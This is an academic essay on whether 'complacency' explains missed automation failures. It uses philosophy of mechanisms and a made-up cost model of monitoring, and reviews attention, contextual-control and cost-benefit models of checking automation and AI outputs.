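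De Boer and Dekker also object that the model is "normative" because it compares an operator's attention with an optimal standard, and they infer that it treats bad outcomes as human error. The model does use such a standard, but their inference is hasty because the model also lists the design of the automation and the demands of the job among the causes.

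## What a mechanistic explanation would have to specify

The model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* has steps that researchers can observe, but it begins with a "complacency potential" that nobody has measured well. Philosophers of science have used examples, mostly from biology, to study how scientists fill such gaps.

### Mechanisms and filler terms

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from starting conditions to an end state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* credits the paper with bringing together several strands of earlier work. One of the paper's examples is how a signal passes between nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing that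 cell's voltage. Anyone who knows these steps can think of several ways to block the signal.

When a biologist writes a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever the biologist can't specify that activity. The usual account of complacency runs from contentment to infrequent checking to a miss, but it doesn't specify how contentment leads to infrequent checking.

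Machamer and colleagues call a description with such gaps a sketch. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed the source of energy and where the proteins were assembled, but no step that put the amino acids in the right order. A year later the molecular biologist James Watson adapted an idea of the physicist George Gamow and proposed that RNA contains holes of different shapes, each of which fits a particular amino acid. This filled the gap, but biologists soon found that most of a cell's RNA hardly differs between species, so holes in it could not account for the great variety of proteins. Watson's proposal was wrong but still useful, because it was specific enough for the evidence to count against it.

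In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver uses "filler terms" to mean words that hide gaps in an explanation, such as "encode", "process" and "represent" in neuroscience. A filler term is harmless if everyone knows that it marks unfinished work, or if scientists can replace it with the details, as they can with "coding" in DNA. It holds up progress when people forget that it was provisional and have "only an illusion of understanding". Dekker had earlier warned in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* that large psychological labels may give investigators "the illusion of understanding human error".

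"Complacency" is a filler term when it means some unspecified process in the pilot that led to the miss. Defining it as looking at the display less than twice a minute at least describes the behaviour, though not its cause.

Researchers can remove the filler without explaining monitoring in terms of brain cells. Machamer and colleagues observe that researchers in every field stop at a level they consider unproblematic. Molecular biologists usually stop at chemical bonds and leave out the underlying quantum physics. People who study monitoring could stop at looks, delays and choices between tasks. Machamer and colleagues suspected that their analysis might extend to cognition but did not argue for it, so applying it to a pilot goes a step beyond their paper.

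### The requirements and the reasons for them

An explanation of missed failures that contained no filler terms would have to specify:

- a measure of the operator's behaviour that doesn't depend on whether they missed the failure
- the inputs to that behaviour, including the automation's past reliability, the cost of a look, competing tasks and what the display shows
- a rule that turns those inputs into behaviour
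- how the behaviour changes over time
- the cases in which no miss should occur
- the effect of a change in the design
- a benchmark for calling any amount of checking "too little".

The explanation is circular without a separate measure of behaviour. Looking rate is an obvious candidate, as in the example of the 100 operators. Craver adds that scientists should be able to detect a real part of a mechanism by several independent methods. Neuroscientists came to believe in the channels that let sodium into nerve cells partly because they could purify the channels, record from them one at a time and see them through an electron microscope. Researchers could measure looking rate with an eye tracker and with displays that stay covered until the operator presses a button. If the two methods gave very different rates, neither would be a safe basis for an explanation.

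The inputs matter because the same person may check often in one situation and rarely in another. One input that is easy to overlook is what the display shows. The *Field Guide* describes a warning light as a "threshold crossing device", which comes on when some value passes a limit. It doesn't show how far the value is past the limit or whether that matters. The light in the VIP jet had been on for four months, so the pilots would have learned nothing new from another glance at it. An explanation that ignored this input would amount to criticising them for not looking at something uninformative.

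Besides listing the inputs that influence checking, a mechanistic explanation should include a rule that predicts the direction of their effects, such as less checking when the operator is busy, and preferably the size.

Even an accurate rule may describe behaviour without explaining it. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that closely reproduced the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve, but they insisted that the equations did not explain it. They did not know how the cell's membrane let more sodium and potassium through at the right moments. Craver distinguishes how a thing might work from how it does work. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. A rule that predicts looking rates might describe a process that no operator goes through, so researchers need evidence about the process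 as well as accurate predictions.

The explanation would have to specify how an operator's checking changes over time, because complacency is supposed to develop. In the 1993 experiments, for instance, the effect of constant reliability took time to appear. An average over a whole session can't distinguish an operator who checked less and less from one who checked rarely from the start.

Explaining why an effect sometimes fails to occur is just as important. The mechanism of nerve impulses explains why the poison tetrodotoxin stops them, since it blocks the sodium channels they depend on. The closest case in monitoring is the 1993 group who had no other tasks and caught the automation's failures very efficiently. Trust in a reliable machine cannot easily explain their performance on its own, because they supervised the same kind of automation as the people who had other tasks.

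Changing a design can test whether somebody understands more than a regularity. Craver describes experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which seven chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli added a trap to the bottom of the tube, only three learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When he turned the tube over, making the trap harmless, those three kept using the far end. Craver concludes that they had learned a crude rule without understanding the tube. The inverted tube is weak evidence for this, because the old habit still produced a peanut, so they had no reason to change it. But Craver's general point is sound. An airline that knows only that misses become more common as automation improves can't tell whether a brighter warning, a closer display or a lighter workload would reduce them.

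### One operator and three machines

Researchers have published computational models of complacency, such as *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), but a much simpler invented rule can illustrate the requirements.

Suppose an operator looks at a display at random moments, on average r times a minute, and an automation failure stays visible for w minutes. The operator misses the failure if they don't look during that time, and the chance of this is exp(−rw). If the operator looks once a minute on average and the failure is visible for one minute, the chance of a miss is about 37%.

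Checking has a cost, because the operator could be doing something else. Let each look cost c and each miss cost L, and let failures arrive at a rate of f per minute. The average cost per minute is then

cr + fL exp(−rw)

The first part rises as the operator looks more often, and the second falls. The total is lowest when one more look would cost exactly as much as it saves, which happens at

r = (1/w) ln(fLw/c)

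where ln is the natural logarithm. If fLw is less than c, even the first look costs more than it saves, and the cheapest policy is never to look. The invented rule is that operators look at this cheapest rate.

Suppose the same operator now has three machines that differ only in how often they fail. Each failure is visible for one minute, and the penalty is 1,000 for missing a failure and 1 for each look.

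| Failures per minute (f) | Average time between failures | Looks per minute | Failures missed | Misses per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 minutes | 3.0 | 5% | 1 |
| 0.002 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.69 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 0 | 100% | 0.5 |

The operator has the same rule, incentives and eyesight throughout. Someone who saw only the percentages might still call the operator vigilant with the first machine and complacent with the third.

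The last column shows that the second machine has as many unnoticed failures as the first, even though it fails a tenth as often. The operator looks less often, by exactly enough to cancel the improvement. At the optimal rate of looking, the number of misses per minute is c/(Lw), which does not depend on how often the machine fails. A more reliable machine leads to fewer misses only when the operator has stopped looking altogether.

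The rule also gives definite predictions about design. The next table starts from the second machine and changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the second machine | Looks per minute | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 50% |
| A closer display halves the cost of a look | 1.39 | 25% |
| The failure stays visible for two minutes | 0.69 | 25% |
| A competing task doubles the cost of a look | 0 | 100% |

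Moving the display and extending the warning both halve the misses. But moving the display makes operators look twice as often, while extending the warning doesn't change how often they look, so a gaze recording could show whether each change worked as the rule implies.

Misses should almost disappear when the penalty for looking is close to zero. If an operator had no other work and the penalty for each look at the second machine were only 0.01, the rule would give 5.3 looks a minute and a miss rate of 0.5%. This fits the 1993 results for people who only had to monitor.

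The rule fits the rest of that experiment less well. It assumes that the operator knows the current failure rate, so two periods with the same failure rate should produce the same amount of checking, whatever the rate was earlier. To explain why detection was worse under constant reliability, the rule would also have to describe how operators learn a machine's failure rate and when they stop revising their estimate.

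### Observations that would refute the rule

A defender could make the rule fit any single looking rate by choosing a convenient cost for a miss. But L and c affect the rate only through their ratio, so one observation fixes that ratio, and the rule can then be tested on the other machines. Between the first and second machines, the looking rate should fall by 2.3 a minute (the natural logarithm of ten), whatever the operator thinks a miss or a look costs, provided that they keep looking and their costs stay the same. If operators who knew both failure rates slowed down by only 0.5 looks a minute, the rule would be wrong.

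Researchers could run most of this test without waiting for failures. The second machine fails about once in eight hours, so observing 20 failures would take about 167 hours. An eye tracker would record about 42 looks an hour.

The gaps between looks are a further test. If looks are random and average 0.69 a minute, half of the gaps should last longer than a minute and about 6% longer than four minutes. People who scan their instruments in a regular circuit would have few gaps that long. Craver recommends looking for by-products like these, which may not affect the outcome but help distinguish one mechanism from another. For example, when a sodium channel opens, a tiny electric charge moves across the membrane. This movement apparently does nothing for the nerve, but any correct account of the channel has to explain it.

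The rule could fail in a different way for the third machine. An operator who never looks at the machine can find out that it has got worse only by suffering the consequences. Sensible people would probably glance at it now and then to check. If they did, the rule would fail for very reliable machines, and researchers would have to add to it the value of the information gained by looking.

A failed prediction does not necessarily refute the whole account. Machamer and colleagues describe how scientists try to find the faulty part of a mechanism and then replace it. If operators checked at the predicted rates but missed more failures than predicted, the faulty part would probably be the assumption that looking is enough to detect a failure.

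The explanation would also have to change if people differed consistently. Suppose a second operator minds a miss only half as much as the first. This person should make 0.69 fewer looks a minute, which gives 2.3 with the first machine and none with the second. If a measurement made with one machine predicted how the same person checked the other, some version of "complacency potential" would belong in the explanation, as a number representing how little the person minds a miss.

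### Looking without noticing

An operator can look straight at a failed display and not realise that anything is wrong. Let q be the probability that the operator notices a visible failure on any one look. If each look succeeds or fails independently of the others, the probability of a miss becomes exp(−qrw).

Two groups of operators could then miss the same number of failures for different reasons. In the table, a failure stays visible for one minute.

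| | Group that looks rarely | Group that overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Looks per minute | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Chance of noticing at each look (q) | 100% | 40% |
| Misses per 100 failures | 30 | 30 |
| Misses with no look at the failure | 30 | 5 |
| Misses despite at least one look | 0 | 25 |

A gaze recording would separate the groups in a way that counting misses would not. The people who seldom look at the display need a lighter workload or a display that is quicker to check. These changes would do little for the others, who already look three times a minute and need a clearer sign that something has failed.

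When failures are rare, this may affect both how people look and whether they notice a failure when they do. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in an artificial version of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They had to respond to every image, so skipped images can't explain the difference. They did give up sooner when tools were rare, which suggests that records should include how long each look lasted as well as when it happened. If operators miss more failures with a more reliable machine, researchers who assume that the operators stopped looking could therefore be wrong about the cause.

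Gaze recordings don't always show what an operator noticed, because people can notice a flashing light without looking at it and can look at a dial while thinking about something else. Pausing a simulation to question operators could help distinguish those who remember the wrong reading from those who remember the right reading and thought it was normal.

### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can infer complacency from a missed failure alone. An operator with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even an ideal monitor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Anyone who calls an operator complacent therefore has to show that the operator looked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

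The invented operator illustrates their argument, missing half of the second machine's failures while looking at exactly the rate that minimizes cost. But the same arithmetic shows how much a benchmark depends on who sets it. If the employer thinks a miss costs 10,000 rather than 1,000, then by the employer's reckoning the operator should look 3.0 times a minute instead of 0.69. They disagree about how much a miss matters, which can't be settled by recording the operator's eyes. The employer could bring the operator's rate closer to 3.0 by reducing the cost of each look, for instance by taking away another task.

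The benchmark also depends on what people can do. If the operator could look exactly once a minute, every failure that stayed visible for a minute would coincide with a look. The total penalty would be 1 per minute, compared with 1.69 for the best random looking, which still misses half of the failures. Compared with a regular monitor, the random one looks too little and at the wrong times. An experiment would have to test whether pilots could keep to such a schedule during a busy approach. If they can't, a timer might do it for them.

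Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied a benchmark of this type to existing data from a simulated flying task. They assigned penalties to the ways participants could divide their attention and calculated the best strategy. People with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher monitoring penalties than the others, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with that explanation. If complacency grows with experience of a reliable machine, monitoring should have moved away from the optimum.

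In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In the invented example, an operator should look much less at a more reliable machine. Someone who looked at a machine less as it improved would therefore do badly by the first benchmark and well by the second. A researcher would have to justify choosing one set of assumptions about the task over the other before calling that person complacent.

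Some cases are clear on almost any benchmark. Suppose an operator is monitoring the first machine but believes it fails as rarely as the second. Looking 0.69 times a minute, they miss 10 failures in every 1,000 minutes, where a well-informed operator would miss 1. They also notice about five failures in an eight-hour shift, when their belief would lead them to expect about one every two shifts. On the first morning, looking at that rate would be an honest mistake, but an operator who kept to it after several such shifts would be neglecting evidence they had seen themselves, which is close to what Kawall means by complacency.

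### Performance and states of mind

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel proposed replacing folk models by studying performance instead of states of mind and letting a model's parameters determine what researchers measure. The looking-rate rule follows this advice fairly closely. Researchers can record its parameters, which are how often the operator looks, how long a failure stays visible and how often failures happen. In a laboratory, the experimenter can also set the costs by paying people for a second task and fining them for each miss.

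But a chart showing that a pilot looked at the autopilot's display less and less during a flight describes the pilot's behavior well without explaining it. The rule explains the behavior on the assumption that the operator has some idea of how often the machine fails and how much a miss would matter. Outside a laboratory, an investigator has to infer these states of mind.

Dekker's own method also depends on such inferences, since the *Field Guide* promises to help investigators "reverse engineer" the "evolving mindset" of people caught up in an accident. The two texts are compatible if the objection is to inferring a state of mind from the bad outcome. An investigator can instead use a machine's maintenance log, the operator's training and the last few hundred flights to estimate what the operator expected of the machine. Saying that the operator expected one failure in eight hours is also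 more definite than saying the operator was "complacent", because the machine's record can make that rate more or less plausible.

Dekker might still object to the whole approach. In *Why we need new accident models*, he criticises current models of aerospace accidents for using "mechanistic metaphors" for the inner workings and failings of operators and organisations. He thinks such models have difficulty with drift into failure, which he considers a large part of the remaining risk in otherwise very safe systems.

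Part of this objection assumes a narrower idea of mechanism than the one philosophers use. Machamer and colleagues warn against thinking of mechanisms only as systems of parts that push and pull. In the looking-rate example, the mechanism includes the display, the machine and the operator's other work as well as the operator, and a miss can occur even when no part of the operator has failed.

The rule can also reproduce a simple kind of drift. With the second machine, the share of failures the crew misses is half the cost of a look. Suppose that every year an airline adds a small duty to the same phase of flight, and each one raises the cost of a look by 0.1. The share missed would rise by five percentage points a year, from 50% to 100% in ten years, and no single year's change would seem dangerous. But the cost is an input to the rule, so the rule can't explain why the airline kept adding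 duties. An investigator would need a separate account of how managers decide what crews have time for, and "organisational complacency" would be a filler term there too.

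## Existing models checked against that specification

The looking-rate rule was an invented example, but researchers have published models of how people monitor machines that don't need complacency as a cause. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues' model predicts which display an operator will look at, Erik Hollnagel's describes how far ahead an operator plans, and several recent models predict whether people will check an AI's answer.

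### Wickens's attention model

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, wrote the chance that an operator looks at a particular display as

P(scan) = S − E + E + V

In the SEEV model, S is the display's salience, or how much it stands out. The first E is the effort of looking at the display, which makes the operator less likely to look. The second E is expectancy, which depends on how often the operator expects something to happen there. V is the value of the task the display serves. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe how these factors direct the gaze of a simulated operator in a NASA program.

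As a made-up example, suppose a display scores 1 for salience, 1 for effort, 4 for expectancy and 4 for value, for a total of 8. All the other displays together also score 8. If operators divide their looks in proportion to the scores, half go to this display. Automation that makes events there rarer might lower the expectancy to 1, which would reduce the total to 5 and the share of looks to 38%, even though the operator is no more contented than before.

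The display would still score 4 and get a third of the looks if the operator expected nothing to happen on it, because the formula adds expectancy and value. In the looking-rate rule, the failure rate multiplies the cost of a miss, so an operator who expects no failures never looks. Researchers could test which model is right by recording how often people look at a display that matters a great deal but has never changed.

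The formula's free parameters are the scores and the weight of each factor. An analyst who chose them after seeing where people had looked could fit almost any pattern.

### The robotic arm

Wickens and his colleagues used the model to predict complacency in 36 trained people who operated a simulated robotic arm like the one on the International Space Station. The task was difficult because they had to combine three camera views to judge the arm's position. They steered entirely by hand, with an orange line that marked the recommended path, or with an autopilot that followed the line.

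After several hours of practice with automation that never failed, the participants completed seven trials. The automation worked perfectly in the first six, but in the seventh it had the wrong coordinates, and the orange line led into a table. The warning of nearby hazards failed too. For a fair comparison, the experimenters also gave wrong coordinates to people steering by hand.

More automation made the routine trials faster and more accurate. On the seventh trial, the arm hit something or came too close most often when the autopilot was in control. Results with the orange line were little worse than with steering by hand.

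The model predicted this pattern for two reasons. An autopilot moves the arm smoothly, so the display that would reveal an error changes less, and people who use an autopilot expect fewer failures. Both lower the expectancy score, so operators look at that display later and notice the error later. The predicted and observed rates of collisions and near misses correlated at 0.97.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because it rests on only three points, one for each condition. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly about one time in thirteen. A correlation also doesn't reflect the overall level, so it would have been the same if people had hit twice as many hazards in every condition. They did worse than the model predicted, which Wickens explained by saying "The eyeball is attending. The mindball is not."

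He may be right that people looked at the display without noticing the error. The team's model already had a step for noticing, and Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) had compared that step with miss rates for unexpected events in 25 earlier studies. But the failed hazard warning is another possible explanation, since people may have taken its silence to mean that the path was clear. A gaze recording from the seventh trial could help distinguish between these explanations.

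The same group later built a broader model for long space missions, which also accounts for how reliable the automation is and how noticeable its failures are. Across four conditions, its predictions correlated at 0.99 with the time people took to detect a fault and at 0.88 with the time they took to repair it. The first figure would be hard to get by chance. In a stronger test, other researchers would set the scores in advance for a task the model's developers had never studied.

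### Hollnagel's contextual control model

Hollnagel's model has four modes of control. In strategic mode, people plan well ahead with several goals in mind, and in tactical mode they follow a known procedure. In opportunistic mode they respond to whatever stands out, and in scrambled mode they barely plan their next action. The mode depends on context, especially on how much time people think they have.

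The model fits the 1973 Boston crash quite well. A researcher could describe the hurried crew's preoccupation with the flight director as a drop from tactical to opportunistic control.

*Testing Hollnagels Contextual Control Model* (Stanton et al.) studied teams running a simulated energy distribution system. Observers could reliably sort the teams' behaviour into the model's four modes. As Hollnagel had predicted, teams moved through the modes in order and did not, for example, jump from strategic to scrambled.

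This prediction could have failed, but it wasn't very risky. Even if teams changed mode at random, half of the possible changes would be between neighbouring modes. Observers who code behaviour at short intervals will also tend to catch a team in the intermediate modes on its way from one extreme to the other.

The model is less able to explain the misses that people usually call complacency. In the 1993 experiments, constant reliability led to more misses even though both groups were equally busy, so available time can't explain the difference. A defender could say that the automation's record is part of the context, but the model would then need a rule for how that record changes the mode. Without one, "context" is as flexible as "the situation" in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model.

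The modes can also lead to circular explanations. Observers classify a team as scrambled because its actions look disordered, so the classification can't explain the disorder. Hollnagel and Dekker made the same objection to complacency. A researcher could avoid this by predicting the mode from the time available, before watching the team.

### Whether an AI's answer is worth checking

Cost-benefit models treat checking as a choice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they gain by being right. Earlier experiments had found that explanations did not stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected this was because checking the explanations had taken about as much work as doing the task.

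Five studies tested this with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong answer. In hard mazes, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, explanations reduced overreliance. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers paid more.

The researchers derived these predictions from the framework and tested them in new conditions, but they predicted only the direction of each effect. The free parameter is how unpleasant a person finds the effort, which they tried to measure in the fifth study by finding out how much money an explanation was worth to people. They also suggest that people weigh costs and benefits "subconsciously", so nobody can refute the account by reporting that they never thought about costs.

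Most of the evidence in these studies is about accepted errors, which may not show who checked. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured checking separately, in an experiment where people used a language model's answers with different displays of the model's uncertainty. With uncertainty shown for the relations stated in an answer, people averaged 0.157 web searches when the AI was right and 0.339 when it was wrong. With no uncertainty display, they checked wrong answers no more than right ones.

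A cost-benefit model can explain this, because the display showed people where a search was more likely to be worthwhile. So can Wickens's model, if the display made doubtful answers more salient. To distinguish between the models, an experimenter could keep the display and vary the payment for correct answers. Information about uncertainty doesn't always help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which displaying the automation's confidence did not make people use its advice more accurately, although theories of monitoring imply that the display should change how much people check.

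Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes predictions about amounts. Suppose an AI's draft contains an error with probability q, and a person who checks it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. Repairing an error costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later on. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above a threshold

q† = κ/(c − R)

and the best time to spend on it is κ ln(q/q†). With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. A person should spend about 12 minutes on a draft from an AI that errs 10% of the time and about 4 minutes if it errs 2% of the time. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. As in the looking-rate example, the better machine saves time without reducing the number of misses, until it is so good that nobody should check it.

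The model replaces "complacency" with the ratio between a person's believed error rate and the true one. In this example, someone who thinks the AI's error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work per draft if the true rate is above 8.5%. But the additional errors that person misses leave them 33.5 minutes worse off overall.

Lijo tested two predictions, specified beforehand, on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But it switched from checking almost nothing to checking nearly everything, rather than increasing its checks gradually as the model also predicts. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared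 with none before. These results may not carry over to people.

Some evidence suggests that people do make such calculations. Programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Repeated success made further checks seem less worthwhile. But some said they had checked less without noticing, which fits a habit better than a choice. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on diagnostic automation as its reliability rises, but by less than the improvement warrants. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliable machines generally make people trust them too much.

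Few of these models describe how checking changes with experience. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) does, and predicts that people who have been told an assistant is unreliable will regain confidence as it keeps being right. Its evidence so far comes from simulations. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when a person should confirm the steps of an AI agent's work if the only goal is to save time. For very accurate agents, where saving time gives people little reason to check, it still recommends occasional checks to keep users from "becoming fully complacent".

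### How the models score

The table marks each kind of model against the requirements for a mechanistic explanation. The last row adds whether it has predicted anything new.

| Requirement | Attention model | Contextual control model | Cost-benefit models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure separate from the miss | Yes, looks at each display | Partly, since observers judge the mode from behaviour | Yes for searches or figures checked, no for accepted errors |
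| Inputs | Four factors that an analyst scores | Time, and a loosely defined context | Error rate, effort and the cost of a miss |
| Rule | A sum of scores | An order of modes, without thresholds | The amount of checking that costs least overall |
| Change over time | Only if the analyst changes the expectancy score | Yes, as time runs short | Mostly no, except in simulations of learning |
| Cases with no miss | Conspicuous failures on displays that change often | Ample time | Costly errors that are easy to find |
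| Effect of a new design | Yes | Only through the time it leaves | Yes |
| Benchmark for "too little" | No | No | Yes, once somebody sets the cost of a miss |
| New cases predicted | Differences between a few conditions, tested by its developers | The order in which teams changed mode | Directions of effects in people, and in an AI reviewer |

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

A model of missed failures is useful only if there is a stable effect to explain. The supposed effect is that the more of a task automation takes over, the better things go while it works and the worse people cope when it fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack analogy (the higher the tree, the harder it falls). The 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues supported it, and also found that operators lost situation awareness as automation increased. Wickens describes the effect on situation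 awareness as weak and says it may not have caused the poor performance.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the analogy in 2020 with an experiment in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three professional operators dealt with a stuck-open relief valve while automation carried out varying amounts of the operating procedure. The degree of automation had no reliable effect on how quickly or how well they responded. Crews did better on the researchers' measure of situation awareness when there was more automation.

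Skraaning and Jamieson then argued in 2024 that researchers needed a broader idea of automation failure, and Mica Endsley criticized the earlier experiment in her reply. She thought that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference and that the operators would have expected another stuck valve after the first. The questionnaire on awareness came at the end, when crews might already have worked out what had happened. She also wrote that the operators had no competing tasks.

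In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson pointed to a larger analysis with data from two more scenarios, which again found no effect on response time or performance. They calculated that it had a 94% chance of detecting a real effect, though that figure depends on the assumed effect size. They also said the crews had several problems to handle at once, and many still failed to find the right way to isolate the valve.

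This answers the complaint about competing tasks, but not the one about surprise. A crew can expect a valve to stick and still struggle to fix it. In the robotic arm experiment, people faced their first failure after hours of perfect automation, whereas the crews in the nuclear simulator faced similar faults repeatedly. Both results could be right, because the first experiment mainly tests whether people notice an unexpected failure, and the second whether they can manage a fault they have reason to look for.

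Endsley's other defence was that the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, so a few contrary studies can't refute it. This is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test until somebody says how much the probability should rise and under what conditions. She also cited 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation and classed 58% of them as cases in which people were out of touch with what was happening. Those cases show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but a list of accidents can't show whether more automation makes it more common.

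Skraaning and Jamieson read the analogy as a universal law, and their results count against that law. Endsley's own list of influences, including competing tasks, training and the clarity of displays, suggests a narrower claim that more automation makes failures worse under certain conditions. An air traffic control experiment that Wickens describes fits the narrower claim. Forty-eight people with experience in air traffic control used an aid that advised them how to keep aircraft apart. The first time its advice was wrong, many failed to prevent a conflict, but a display of the aircraft's altitudes greatly reduced the problem.

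The attention model can allow for such differences because it predicts late detection only when automation lowers the score of the display that would reveal the failure. Researchers could calculate the scores for the nuclear control room before the next experiment there. If the model predicted little change in where crews looked, and a gaze recording confirmed it, the missing effect would support the model.

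### Design and organisation

Hollnagel and Dekker make the more basic objection that such models treat people as components. They argue that human factors research has done this since it began, and has borrowed its vocabulary from engineering. A simple machine has a fixed list of inputs, outputs and internal states, with rules for moving between them. But people interpret the same information differently depending on the context, and they make up for gaps in the design by varying what they do.

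One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing insisted that pilots who had flown earlier 737s needed no extra training, and pilots did not know about new software that could push the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed. A model of where the pilots looked would take the displays and the pilots' training as given, so it could not explain why nobody had told them about the software.

Another example is harder for Wickens's formula to accommodate. Anaesthetic teams with a new patient monitor worked out an elaborate routine for setting up what they came to call the "normal" screen before each operation, so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The formula treats effort as a property of the display, but these teams had changed the display to reduce the effort. The formula could predict where they would look after they rearranged the screen, but not that they would rearrange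 it.

Models of attention are still useful for design despite the objection. An engineer can use one to compare two layouts before building either, and the altitude display in the air traffic control experiment helped without any change in the controllers. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking workers what obstacles they face and why their way of working makes sense. The answers could reveal an input that a modeller has left out, but the modeller can't tell from them how much less often people will miss failures once the obstacle is gone.

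Some models do include the employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result, and an employer with its own stake in the outcome. The next table uses the paper's illustrative values, in which the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. It assumes a moderately efficient worker who finds the AI's errors hard to spot, so checking is not worth the effort.

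| What the worker does | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Hands it to the AI and doesn't check | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The worker gains by not checking and the employer loses, even though the worker has no bias or false belief about the AI. An employer who called this complacency would be describing a conflict of interest. The employer could change the worker's choice by making errors easier to find or by giving the worker a larger stake in the result.

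Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, adds the influence of colleagues. The model simulates 400 people who choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. When the AI is poor and the tasks are hard, a measure of overreliance is about 0.30. It rises to about 0.51 if seeing others accept answers unchecked makes doing so more attractive. Biswas built that influence into the simulation, so the result shows what it could do but doesn't establish that real offices work this way. An employer could test this by showing some teams, but not others, how often their colleagues check the AI's answers, then comparing how often each group checks.
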